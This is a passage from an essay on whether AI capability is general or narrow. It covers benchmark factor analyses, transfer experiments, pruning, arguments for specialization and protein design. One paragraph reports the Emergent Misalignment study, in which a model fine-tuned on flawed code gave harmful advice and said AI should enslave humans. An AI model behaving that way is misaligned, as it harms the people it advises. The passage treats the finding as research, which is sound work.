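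A general factor also weakens when the models in a sample are closer together in ability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on several kinds of easy question. In their scores, mathematics and verbal reasoning correlate at 0.77 across all 18 models, but at only 0.27 across the best nine. Benchmarks that have become too easy can have the same effect, because once every leading model scores above 90 per cent, chance may account for most of the remaining differences.

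When Krakauer subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, mostly because of arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so after subtracting it, a model that is above zero on some benchmarks has to be below zero on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and the average in his data is −0.24. Krakauer instead reads the negative correlations as a trade-off, with models gaining on one kind of task at the expense of another.

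Scores in competition mathematics still correlate positively with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in programming. These pairs may be real clusters of related skills like the ones Carroll found in people, although the correlation between competition mathematics and science almost disappeared from one period to the next.

### Causes of the correlations

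A sample of AI models usually mixes older, generally weaker models with newer, generally stronger ones, as if psychologists had tested toddlers and adults together. Release date accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores on Krakauer's benchmarks. After he removed a steady upward trend from each benchmark's scores, the remaining scores still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of their variation. Release date therefore inflates the general factor but does not create it. Age explained much more of the correlation between scores in the Greek children Demetriou and colleagues studied.

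Developers also train models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. A model trained on more of this text will know more history, chemistry and programming, so its scores on all three will rise together even if it applies nothing it learned in one subject to another. This resembles Thomson's sampling model, with facts and phrases in place of his bonds.

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and can train their models for them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to a school teaching to the test. A company that prepares its model for the five best-known benchmarks will raise all five scores, and rivals with less money or interest will fall behind on all five. Psychologists have this problem much less, because children aren't designed to do well on intelligence tests.

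The last common cause is size, which developers measure by counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the network has learned. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark, so a sample of large and small models will show a general factor regardless of how the models work internally.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability. Kearns used scores on 19 short tasks, such as following logical deductions, recommending films and keeping track of objects as people swap them. Kearns fitted a curve to predict each task's scores from the number of parameters, then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. With 19 tasks, this would reduce the first component's share of the variance from about 66 per cent to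 51 per cent.

Model size explains part of the general factor, but a model that does better than expected for its size on one task still tends to do so on the others. Some of this probably comes from the training data, which the number of parameters doesn't measure. A small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a larger one trained on less.

It is also debatable whether researchers should remove size at all. They remove release date because it is a fact about the calendar, but size is a property of the model and may be what makes it more able in general, as processor speed was for the phones in the shop. Removing size tests whether the tasks share anything else, but it doesn't show that the original factor was an illusion.

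Kearns goes further, arguing that the usual general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. When Kearns included size in a new analysis, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 36 per cent, so the general factor seemed to have split in two. But the new analysis also changed the scale of the scores, so that a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counted for more than a rise from 50 to 55. When Kearns changed the scale and left size out, the result was almost the same, at 41 and 37 per cent, so the change of scale seems to have caused the split.

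Finding two factors also doesn't rule out a general factor. Both of Kearns's factors rise with model size, and the method allows factors to correlate, as Carroll's broad abilities correlate in people.

### The uneven abilities of current models

The best AI models still make elementary mistakes, which may seem odd if the general factor is so large. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

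Some drop was inevitable, because small error rates add up. A model that is right 97.8 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same single-attempt score but got all sixteen right 92.4 per cent of the time, because most of its mistakes were repeated on the same few questions.

Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so these figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A person working alone answered the original question from each group of four correctly 90.8 per cent of the time. The best models therefore make fewer mistakes than a typical person, but on different questions. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects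 or following an arrow in the wrong direction.

Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do best on the kinds that people did worst on, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This comparison is rough because the people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, and because the questions were ones that AI had failed. But the five models that helped select the questions showed the same pattern on the full set.

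A model's failure on one question was a poor predictor of whether it would fail the other three in the group. The pheasants that van Horik and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent on near copies of the same task. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while hardly any had trouble with the rest. These models can reason spatially, but some detail of a particular picture makes them fail.

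This unevenness is compatible with a strong general factor. Kelly and colleagues group their questions into mathematics, verbal reasoning, spatial tasks and vision. Across the 18 models, correlations between scores in these four categories range from 0.77 to 0.98, and the first component explains about 90 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the models are worse at vision than at mathematics, but a shared weakness does not affect the factor, and the models that are best at mathematics are usually also the best at vision.

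Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave ten models, most released in 2025, adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use with people. In one test, the player searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. People made mistakes when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, but scored 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. Adding a written description to the picture raised one of GPT-5's scores from 0.63 to 0.99, although the description contained no new information.

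Another test used pattern puzzles, which are among the best measures of *g* in people. The models' scores on the picture version barely correlated (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person.

Abilities are also uneven on the tasks that people do at work. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, with separate versions for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164 to Fable's 167. These differences are fairly small, and both models are near the top on everything.

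Both models fell well short when Epoch tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong and colleagues reported in October 2026 that these two scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a later test of six models, including newer versions of both. None reached the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index, so success on benchmarks doesn't guarantee competence at office work. This may be partly because benchmarks favour questions that are easy to mark, whereas Epoch's tasks required the models to gather context and use tools.

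The business professor Ethan Mollick describes the result as "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he says Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer about simple errors. That fits his experience with long, ambitious projects, but it is too generous in general, because the model got 6.6 per cent of the easy questions wrong on a single attempt in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

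### Can a single scale rank these abilities?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no single scale can measure AI intelligence. They call AI a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill at some tasks with failures that few people would make. An overall score depends on how much weight each task carries, and they think no choice of weights is neutral. Vision, for example, requires a huge amount of processing and seems to call for intelligence, but there is no correct way to weigh it against solving verbal puzzles.

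This argument is weaker when comparing current language models with each other. When scores in different categories correlate as strongly as they do in Kelly and colleagues' results, almost any set of weights will put the models in nearly the same order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all four categories, so it would stay at the top under any weights.

The choice of weights matters much more when comparing a model with a person, because they find different tasks hard. A score that gives most weight to counting objects in pictures will favour the person, and one that gives most weight to logical deduction will favour the model. Saying that an AI "has reached human-level intelligence" is therefore much less meaningful than saying that one AI model is more capable than another.

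Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by one test. People fall for optical illusions, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so a model that miscounts mugs may still be very capable. A high IQ test score also doesn't show that a model has the abilities that go with a high score in humans, because psychologists have established that connection only in people.

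Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring how well a model performs across many tasks instead of searching for a hidden property called intelligence. They point out that a model with a higher score on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles, doesn't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a good reason not to rely on ARC alone, but it is weaker evidence that the two scores have no common cause, since people may vote for an answer because of its style. Breadth of performance may be all that matters to someone choosing a model to buy, but someone who wants to build a model with one skill and not another needs to know why the skills go together.

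### Training one skill and testing the others

Training experiments are a better way to find out because they rule out most other explanations. Two copies of one model have the same size, release date and original training. If a researcher gives one copy extra practice in mathematics and it also gets better at science, the practice must have changed something that both subjects use. In the shop full of phones, a similar test would show that chess and translation were separate, because upgrading one phone's chess program would not improve its translations.

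The simplest experiments change how much a model reasons in writing before it answers, which users can control. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this reasoning in Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's reliability in mathematics fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its reliability in vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. Written reasoning is therefore a shared resource for many tasks, rather like executive processes in people, but it helps little with vision. It can even lower performance. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched it off in four models, the models' scores on multiple-choice pattern puzzles in text went up.

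Maggie Huan and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first examined more than 20 published models trained to reason. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. But these models differed in many ways, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics, using two different methods.

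One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions word by word. Models trained this way often lost abilities they already had. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. With this method, gains in mathematics extended well to other domains.

The two copies started out the same and studied the same subject, so the difference must come from the training method. Huan and colleagues found that imitation greatly changed the model's internal activity and word choice, even on unrelated tasks, whereas reinforcement learning left most of both unchanged. If a model gets worse at other tasks after studying mathematics, the training may simply have overwritten those skills, so the decline is weak evidence about whether they share anything with mathematics. The transfer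 after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because skills with nothing in common should not improve together.

Other experiments suggest that transfer depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems in six domains. Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science by practising in other domains, but to get much better at logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables, they had to practise those tasks themselves. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li and colleagues found instead that mathematics and puzzles helped each other, while practice at programming had mixed effects. The two teams used different puzzles and training material, which may explain the disagreement.

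Cheng and colleagues noticed that the three domains that gained most easily from practice in other subjects were also the ones that appear most often in models' original training data. This suggests that the model may already have had the skill, and that practice in another subject may just have taught it to work more carefully or to use the skill more often.

There is good evidence that training can raise a model's test score substantially without teaching it a new ability. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a small mathematics model but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. The method failed on some other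 families of models, and the study measured improvement in the subject the model practised rather than transfer to other subjects. Even so, studies of transfer need to allow for score gains of this kind.

One way around the problem is to change what a model learns from the start. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained small models with and without computer code. Compared with training only on text, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. These gains are modest, but programs and ordinary prose have little in common on the surface, so this is reasonable evidence of far transfer. Sala and colleagues found no such benefit from cognitive training in people.

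There is also a theoretical reason to expect some benefit from training on varied tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that when a model learns *n* related tasks together, the limit on how much worse it can do on new examples than on its training examples shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so learning four tasks roughly halves it. But the limit applies to the average over all the tasks, so performance on one of them could still get worse. It is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't predict how large the error will be.

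All these training experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. A larger network has room to keep skills separate, but it may also be better at finding what they have in common, so training one skill could help others either less or more than it did in these experiments. In models of the size tested, practice in mathematics helped with science more than with logic puzzles and tables, which fits neither the view that every skill is separate nor the view that there is only one.

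Training a model in one domain can change its behaviour in others, as well as its skills. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. In about 20 per cent of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model seems to have learned something about how to treat people as well as how to write bad code. A developer who trains a general model for one narrow job therefore has to test its behaviour well outside that job.

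## Can a strong narrow system be built without first building a general one?

Engineers built strong narrow systems for chess and Go without building anything general first. For most other work, they now start with a general-purpose model and give it extra training in one subject. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that the best models at mathematics and programming also know about Roman history and home cooking. Extra training doesn't make such a model narrow, because the model usually keeps most of its other knowledge. This approach also requires someone to build the general model first, so any risks that model carries exist before the specialised version does.

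A developer who wants a truly narrow system could instead train a new network on only one subject, or remove everything except the wanted skill from a general model. Michaud and colleagues tried both methods with small networks and found a different obstacle to each.

### Skills that build on simpler skills

Children learn to add before they multiply, and to multiply before they learn algebra. If an AI system's skills also build on one another, training it only on the hardest one may fail. Michaud and colleagues tested this with parity puzzles, which ask whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd or even.

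Suppose a network sees a row of twelve digits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether the number of 1s among certain digits is even or odd. Puzzle A uses the second, fifth and ninth digits. If these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". Puzzle B uses the first, sixth and eleventh. If all three are 1, the answer is "odd". A composite puzzle uses all six digits, which here include five 1s, so the answer is "odd". Some extra digits indicate which puzzle to solve, but the network has to work out from examples with correct answers which of the twelve digits matter.

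The composite puzzle is easy for a network that can already solve A and B, because an even number plus an odd number is always odd. It is very hard without A and B, because changing any one of the six digits reverses the answer. A network that has found five of the digits still does no better than guessing and gets no sign that it is close.

The main experiment used 64 digits and four component puzzles, each depending on four digits, so the composite depended on sixteen. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four components and the composite. Within 2 billion examples, 27 had learned the composite, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. Only a fifth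 of the examples in the mixed training were composites, so the networks trained on the composite alone had seen far more of them than the networks that learned it.

The likely explanation is that a network solves the components in one layer and combines the answers in the next. The 27 successes came from networks with two hidden layers, the layers between input and output. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 succeeded, and they learned much more slowly. Widening the single layer to give both designs about the same number of parameters didn't help, and only 16 succeeded. But even networks with one hidden layer learned faster with the components than without them, so combining answers in a later layer can't be the only benefit.

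These results are sometimes a reason to train on a wider range of tasks, but they don't show that a narrow system needs general training, because the broader training covered only components of the target skill. By the same logic, a chemistry model might need arithmetic and the ability to read, but not chess or persuasion. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about toasters, which an economy can't make without mines and power stations. How narrow a system can be depends on how many prerequisites its main skill has.

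A developer who knew all the prerequisites for a subject could teach only those, but nobody has a complete list for a subject like medicine. Training on almost everything is wasteful, but it makes missing something essential much less likely.

Michaud and colleagues describe their task as fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. Parity is an extreme case because a partial solution doesn't help at all. In most subjects, partial knowledge helps. A doctor who knows half the signs of a disease will diagnose it more often than one who knows none. The researchers also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a huge library of text.

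### Removing everything except the wanted skill

Developers can also prune a network, which means deleting some of its parts, often neurons, the simple units that each combine many incoming signals into one number. If every skill had its own neurons, a developer could easily make a narrow model by keeping the neurons for one skill, such as programming, and deleting the rest.

Networks usually store skills as distributed representations instead. Three switches, each on or off, have eight possible settings, so they can represent the letters A to H. No single switch represents C, and breaking one makes it impossible to tell several letters apart. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks do something similar because they have to represent many more features of the world than they have neurons. Another explanation is that training doesn't reward a network for keeping features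 in separate neurons if a mixed arrangement works just as well.

To find out how much this matters for pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of parity puzzles that depended on different digits. They then tried to keep the networks' ability to solve the composite puzzle from one family and remove their ability to solve the composite from the other. They measured how much each neuron mattered to the puzzle they wanted to keep and deleted the least important neurons first.

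Accuracy on the wanted puzzle fell quickly during pruning. A short period of retraining restored it, and since that was too little to learn the puzzle from scratch, some of the original skill must have survived. A little more training could often bring back part of the unwanted skill too. Some neurons mattered to both families of puzzles, even though the puzzles had nothing in common. In other networks, which differed in size or random starting values, the same pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

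The researchers got better results by training the network on the wanted puzzle with a penalty that pushes it to use fewer neurons. This training minimises:

*L* + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

Here *L* is the error on the wanted puzzle, and each θᵢ is the strength of one connection. The inner sum covers the connections of one neuron *g*, the outer sum covers all the neurons, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A neuron with two connections of strength 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16), or 5, to the outer sum. The penalty pulls on weak neurons as hard as on strong ones, so a neuron that contributes nothing to the wanted puzzle shrinks to zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted one. So further training can separate skills that share neurons, at least in a very small network.

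They then tried more realistic tasks. They started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy and tried to make a smaller one that recognised only even digits, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples than either training a small network from scratch or distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Only pruning consistently reached 97 per cent with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

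Pruning also did best with language models. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained what was left to predict the next piece of text in Python code. The pruned model reached a given level of accuracy with much less data than a model trained from scratch or by distillation. But this comparison excludes the data Meta used to train Llama, so pruning saves work only for someone who already has a general model.

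Deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well, after retraining, as choosing them carefully. In one comparison, the researchers used each method to remove half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The carefully pruned model was better at first, but after about 5,400 steps of retraining both had almost exactly the same error as the original. Llama therefore doesn't seem to have a separate set of neurons for Python.

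This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the careful pruning was partly guesswork. Michaud and colleagues used a quick estimate of each part's importance, since removing every part of Llama in turn to measure it would have taken too long. When they checked a sample, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for channels, so the choice of channels was close to random in both versions. Retraining may also have rebuilt whatever either method destroyed. They accept that more sophisticated pruning might separate skills better.

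A more important limitation is that they tested the pruned digit and Python models only on the skill they wanted to keep. A pruned Llama that predicts Python well may also retain much of its knowledge of history and chemistry, in which case it is smaller than the original but not much narrower. Research on deleting dangerous knowledge from models has tested more directly whether unwanted knowledge is removed.

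Michaud and colleagues end by connecting their work to the dispute about general intelligence. If a model is general because it has learned many separate circuits, each for a particular task, it should be possible to move the useful ones into a small, strong specialist. But a specialist that matches the model could be hard to make if the model's generality comes from a single algorithm.

Pruning alone can't show whether general intelligence is one capacity or a bundle. The skills for solving two unrelated families of parity puzzles became entangled, so skills that are hard to separate don't necessarily share a method. And a single general algorithm might still produce a narrow system if its developers trained it on only one subject.

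### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialised systems should outperform general ones in the long run, however hard it is to extract them from general ones. Every system has limited memory, computing power and training. A system that devotes all of these resources to one task should do better at it than a system that spreads them over many, and a system that spread them equally over infinitely many tasks would have nothing left for any of them.

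They find the same pattern in nature, where a generalist species has traits suited to many environments but not ideal for any of them. Training a machine learning model on one task can also make it worse at another, as happened when Huan and colleagues trained models to imitate worked mathematics solutions.

The argument holds for one task and a fixed budget, but real budgets aren't fixed. Suppose ten subjects each require the same 90 units of training in reading and reasoning, plus 10 in the subject itself. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one general model would need 190. A developer who spent all 190 units on a single subject might well get a better model for that subject. But the general model is likely to attract much more investment, because it has customers in all ten subjects rather than one. This advantage weakens as the subjects have less in common.

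Goldfeder and colleagues also point to models that send each query to a few specialised groups of parameters instead of using the whole network. They see this as an admission that even general systems work best by specialising internally. Such designs suggest that a division of labour is useful in a large network, but they don't show that any one group would be useful on its own, since the groups train together and rely on shared parts of the network.

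The researchers also don't think engineers should go back to programming expert knowledge into their systems by hand. They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge. They think a future protein system may need less built-in biology, but will still do better if it learns only about proteins.

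### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already started a public argument about whether even people are generally intelligent. He said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. One of his examples was chess, which people play badly because they can't remember enough positions to search through all the possible moves, whereas a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, is good only compared with other people.

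In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepted that no finite system can do this and that any practical system has to specialise to some extent. He called a system "general" if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He based this definition on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and he thinks that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

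Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general. They aren't sure that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, a person has limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

That is a good reply to the argument from Turing machines. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. However, the fraction of possible problems that people can solve is a poor measure of generality, because nearly all possible problems are meaningless. Hassabis's point about chess is stronger than his point about Turing machines. People have learned to fly aircraft, perform surgery and write software, although evolution can't have prepared them for any of these in particular.

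The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can quickly learn any useful task, including ones people can't do, and they propose judging it by how fast it learns. This closely resembles general intelligence as a general capacity to learn, although they refuse to call it that. They disagree with Hassabis more about whether one system should have all the resulting skills, and we can learn little about that from human intelligence.

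### What the no free lunch theorem implies

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no free lunch theorems, which many people take to mean that every problem needs its own specialised method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) disagree with that reading in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The version they discuss most, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, covers systems that learn from examples. When such systems sort things into two classes, each one's accuracy on new examples averages exactly 50 per cent over all possible problems.

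Suppose, for example, that someone has studied nine mushrooms and found that all the red ones were poisonous and all the brown ones were safe. The tenth is red. If every possible distribution of poison among the ten is equally likely, then exactly half of the distributions that match the first nine make the tenth poisonous. Judging the tenth by its colour is therefore no more reliable than tossing a coin.

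Specialised systems have no advantage under the theorem, because they also average 50 per cent over all possible problems. A system can beat that average only by making assumptions that suit the problems it faces. The theorem leaves open whether chess, proteins and medicine each need different assumptions or whether a few broad ones would work for all three.

Goldblum and colleagues think that a preference for simple patterns greatly helps a system learn. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A very short program can print "01" half a million times, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results.

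Nearly all possible data resembles the coin tosses. For a random string of *n* binary digits, the chance that a program at least *k* digits shorter can produce it is no more than 2^(1−*k*), so at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten or more digits. The theorem averages over all possible problems, and most of those are like these strings, with no pattern for any system to learn, whereas real data is much easier to compress.

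Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns from them, and the researchers could prove that these patterns would apply to new cases. In other experiments, they showed that a system can try many learning methods and keep whichever does best on held-out data, with little loss of accuracy. A general system can therefore choose its method after seeing the problem.

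This removes the theorem as an objection to general systems, but it isn't an argument against narrow ones. The researchers trained a separate network on each table, so they showed that one design can learn many subjects, not that one trained model should know them all. A company could use the same design to make a hundred narrow systems. To find out which approach works better, we have to compare real systems.

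### Chess, protein structure and mathematics

In chess, narrow programs have been better than any person for decades. Goldfeder and colleagues note that writing one that beats Carlsen is no longer difficult. The rules contain everything a program needs to know, and it can create as many practice games as its developers' budget allows.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold, described in a 2021 paper in *Nature*, is also a narrow system, and it predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids far more accurately than earlier methods did. Its developers trained it on known protein structures and sequences, and they didn't need a general-purpose model first. AlphaFold is probably the best evidence that a narrow system can be extremely useful outside games.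 It also contradicts the claim by Michaud and colleagues that the most competent AI in any domain is now a general system.

In competition mathematics, however, general models overtook specialised ones. In July 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, which was the equivalent of a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer could check. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for gold, and they read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English. DeepMind's model was a version of its general model, Gemini, with some extra mathematical training. General models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

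The 2024 systems also relied partly on general models. There were too few formal problems to train AlphaProof on, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate a large number of problems from ordinary language into formal language. AlphaProof then learned from these.

### Protein design

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer decides what a protein should do and has to find one that does it. Specialised models have led this field too. Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that a system expected to do everything would not match a specialist at working with proteins unless it became specialised internally. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* provided a good test of that prediction.

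OpenAI asked GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, to design small proteins that would attach to five target proteins. For one target, the model proposed how its protein and the target might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9 per cent, attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

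These percentages come from separate experiments, and success depended heavily on the target. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another, so a different choice of targets could have produced a very different average. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The experiment doesn't show how well the general model would have done without them.

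In a second round, the OpenAI models rewrote the sequences of antibodies and antibody fragments. Of 182 new versions of the parts that grip the target, 70 per cent attached to it. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 66 per cent could still attach. These rates are much higher because the models were modifying molecules that already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer benchmarks, where the general models did better:

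| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits against a protein | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

An unreleased research model scored the 43.7 per cent. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark. oaoage also says that the models may have memorised some benchmark answers, and that they are still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, which is AlphaFold's speciality. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so beating it doesn't show that general models can beat the best current specialists. Still, the results count against the prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues, because a general model that also writes code and answers legal questions is now competitive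 in a field that specialised models had dominated.

General models can also take instructions that a pure protein model can't. A biologist can describe the required shape and position in ordinary words, and the model can combine this description with the chemistry and physics it learned in training. Many users may value this more than a few percentage points on a benchmark.

### Specialised versions of general models

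OpenAI has also built specialised models for biology, but it started with general ones. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small version of the general model GPT-4o that OpenAI trained further for protein engineering. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a model for life sciences research whose ability to write code and use tools comes from GPT-5.5.

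The extra specialisation seems to add fairly little. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that GPT-Rosalind answered 75.1 per cent of questions correctly on the first attempt on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. The general model GPT-5.4 scored 73.2 per cent, and the earlier GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent. OpenAI's general models therefore gained about 12 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, while specialisation added only about two. GPT-Rosalind may have a larger advantage in work that BixBench doesn't measure, but a company that relied on specialisation alone could fall behind the next general model quite quickly.

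GPT-Rosalind has a specialised purpose, but it builds on a general model's broad abilities, so it isn't narrow in the sense that matters for containment. The same is true of many products sold as AI for law, medicine or programming. Their existence doesn't show that anyone can build a strong system whose abilities are limited to one of those fields.

### Domains that suit narrow systems

The domains in which narrow systems have done best have plenty of data, a clear way to score an answer and little need for knowledge from elsewhere:

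| Domain | Data | Scoring | Outside knowledge | Strongest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Unlimited games against itself | Win, draw or loss | None | Narrow |
| Protein structure | Many known structures and sequences | Comparison with a measured structure | Little | Narrow |
| Protein design | Many known structures, few laboratory results | Slow laboratory tests | Some, especially for written instructions | Mixed |
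| Competition mathematics | Many problems, few in formal language | Right or wrong | A moderate amount | Narrow in 2024, general since 2025 |
| Office work | Little that is easy to use | Often a matter of judgement | A great deal | General, but below the standard of employees in Epoch's tests |

A narrow system with plenty of data on its own subject doesn't need to learn from other subjects. When data is scarce, a model that has already learned from related subjects has an advantage. This is probably why Llama needed much less Python code than a network trained from scratch to reach the same accuracy.

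General models can also benefit from a clear score, through reinforcement learning, which reduces the advantage it gives narrow systems. In mathematics, where scoring is among the clearest of any subject, specialised systems led general models for only about a year.

The need for outside knowledge seems to matter most. A chess program never has to understand a sentence, but even a simple mathematics problem is written in language and may combine ideas from several fields. In medicine or engineering, a system may need to know about people, laws, prices and materials to give useful advice. It is often hard to predict how much outside knowledge a task will require. In 2024, for example, someone could reasonably have expected mathematics to remain a good subject for specialised systems. With so few domains to compare, these patterns are only a rough guide to others.

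A whole profession rarely has all three features, but some of its tasks do. Discovering a drug involves reading research, choosing a target and dealing with patients, all of which need broad knowledge. Predicting the shape of a protein is one step in this work, and a narrow system can do it very well. OpenAI divided its experiment in roughly this way. The general model worked out how a new protein might bind to its target, and the specialised models handled the steps for which there were large databases to learn from.

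## Can dangerous abilities be kept out of a general model?

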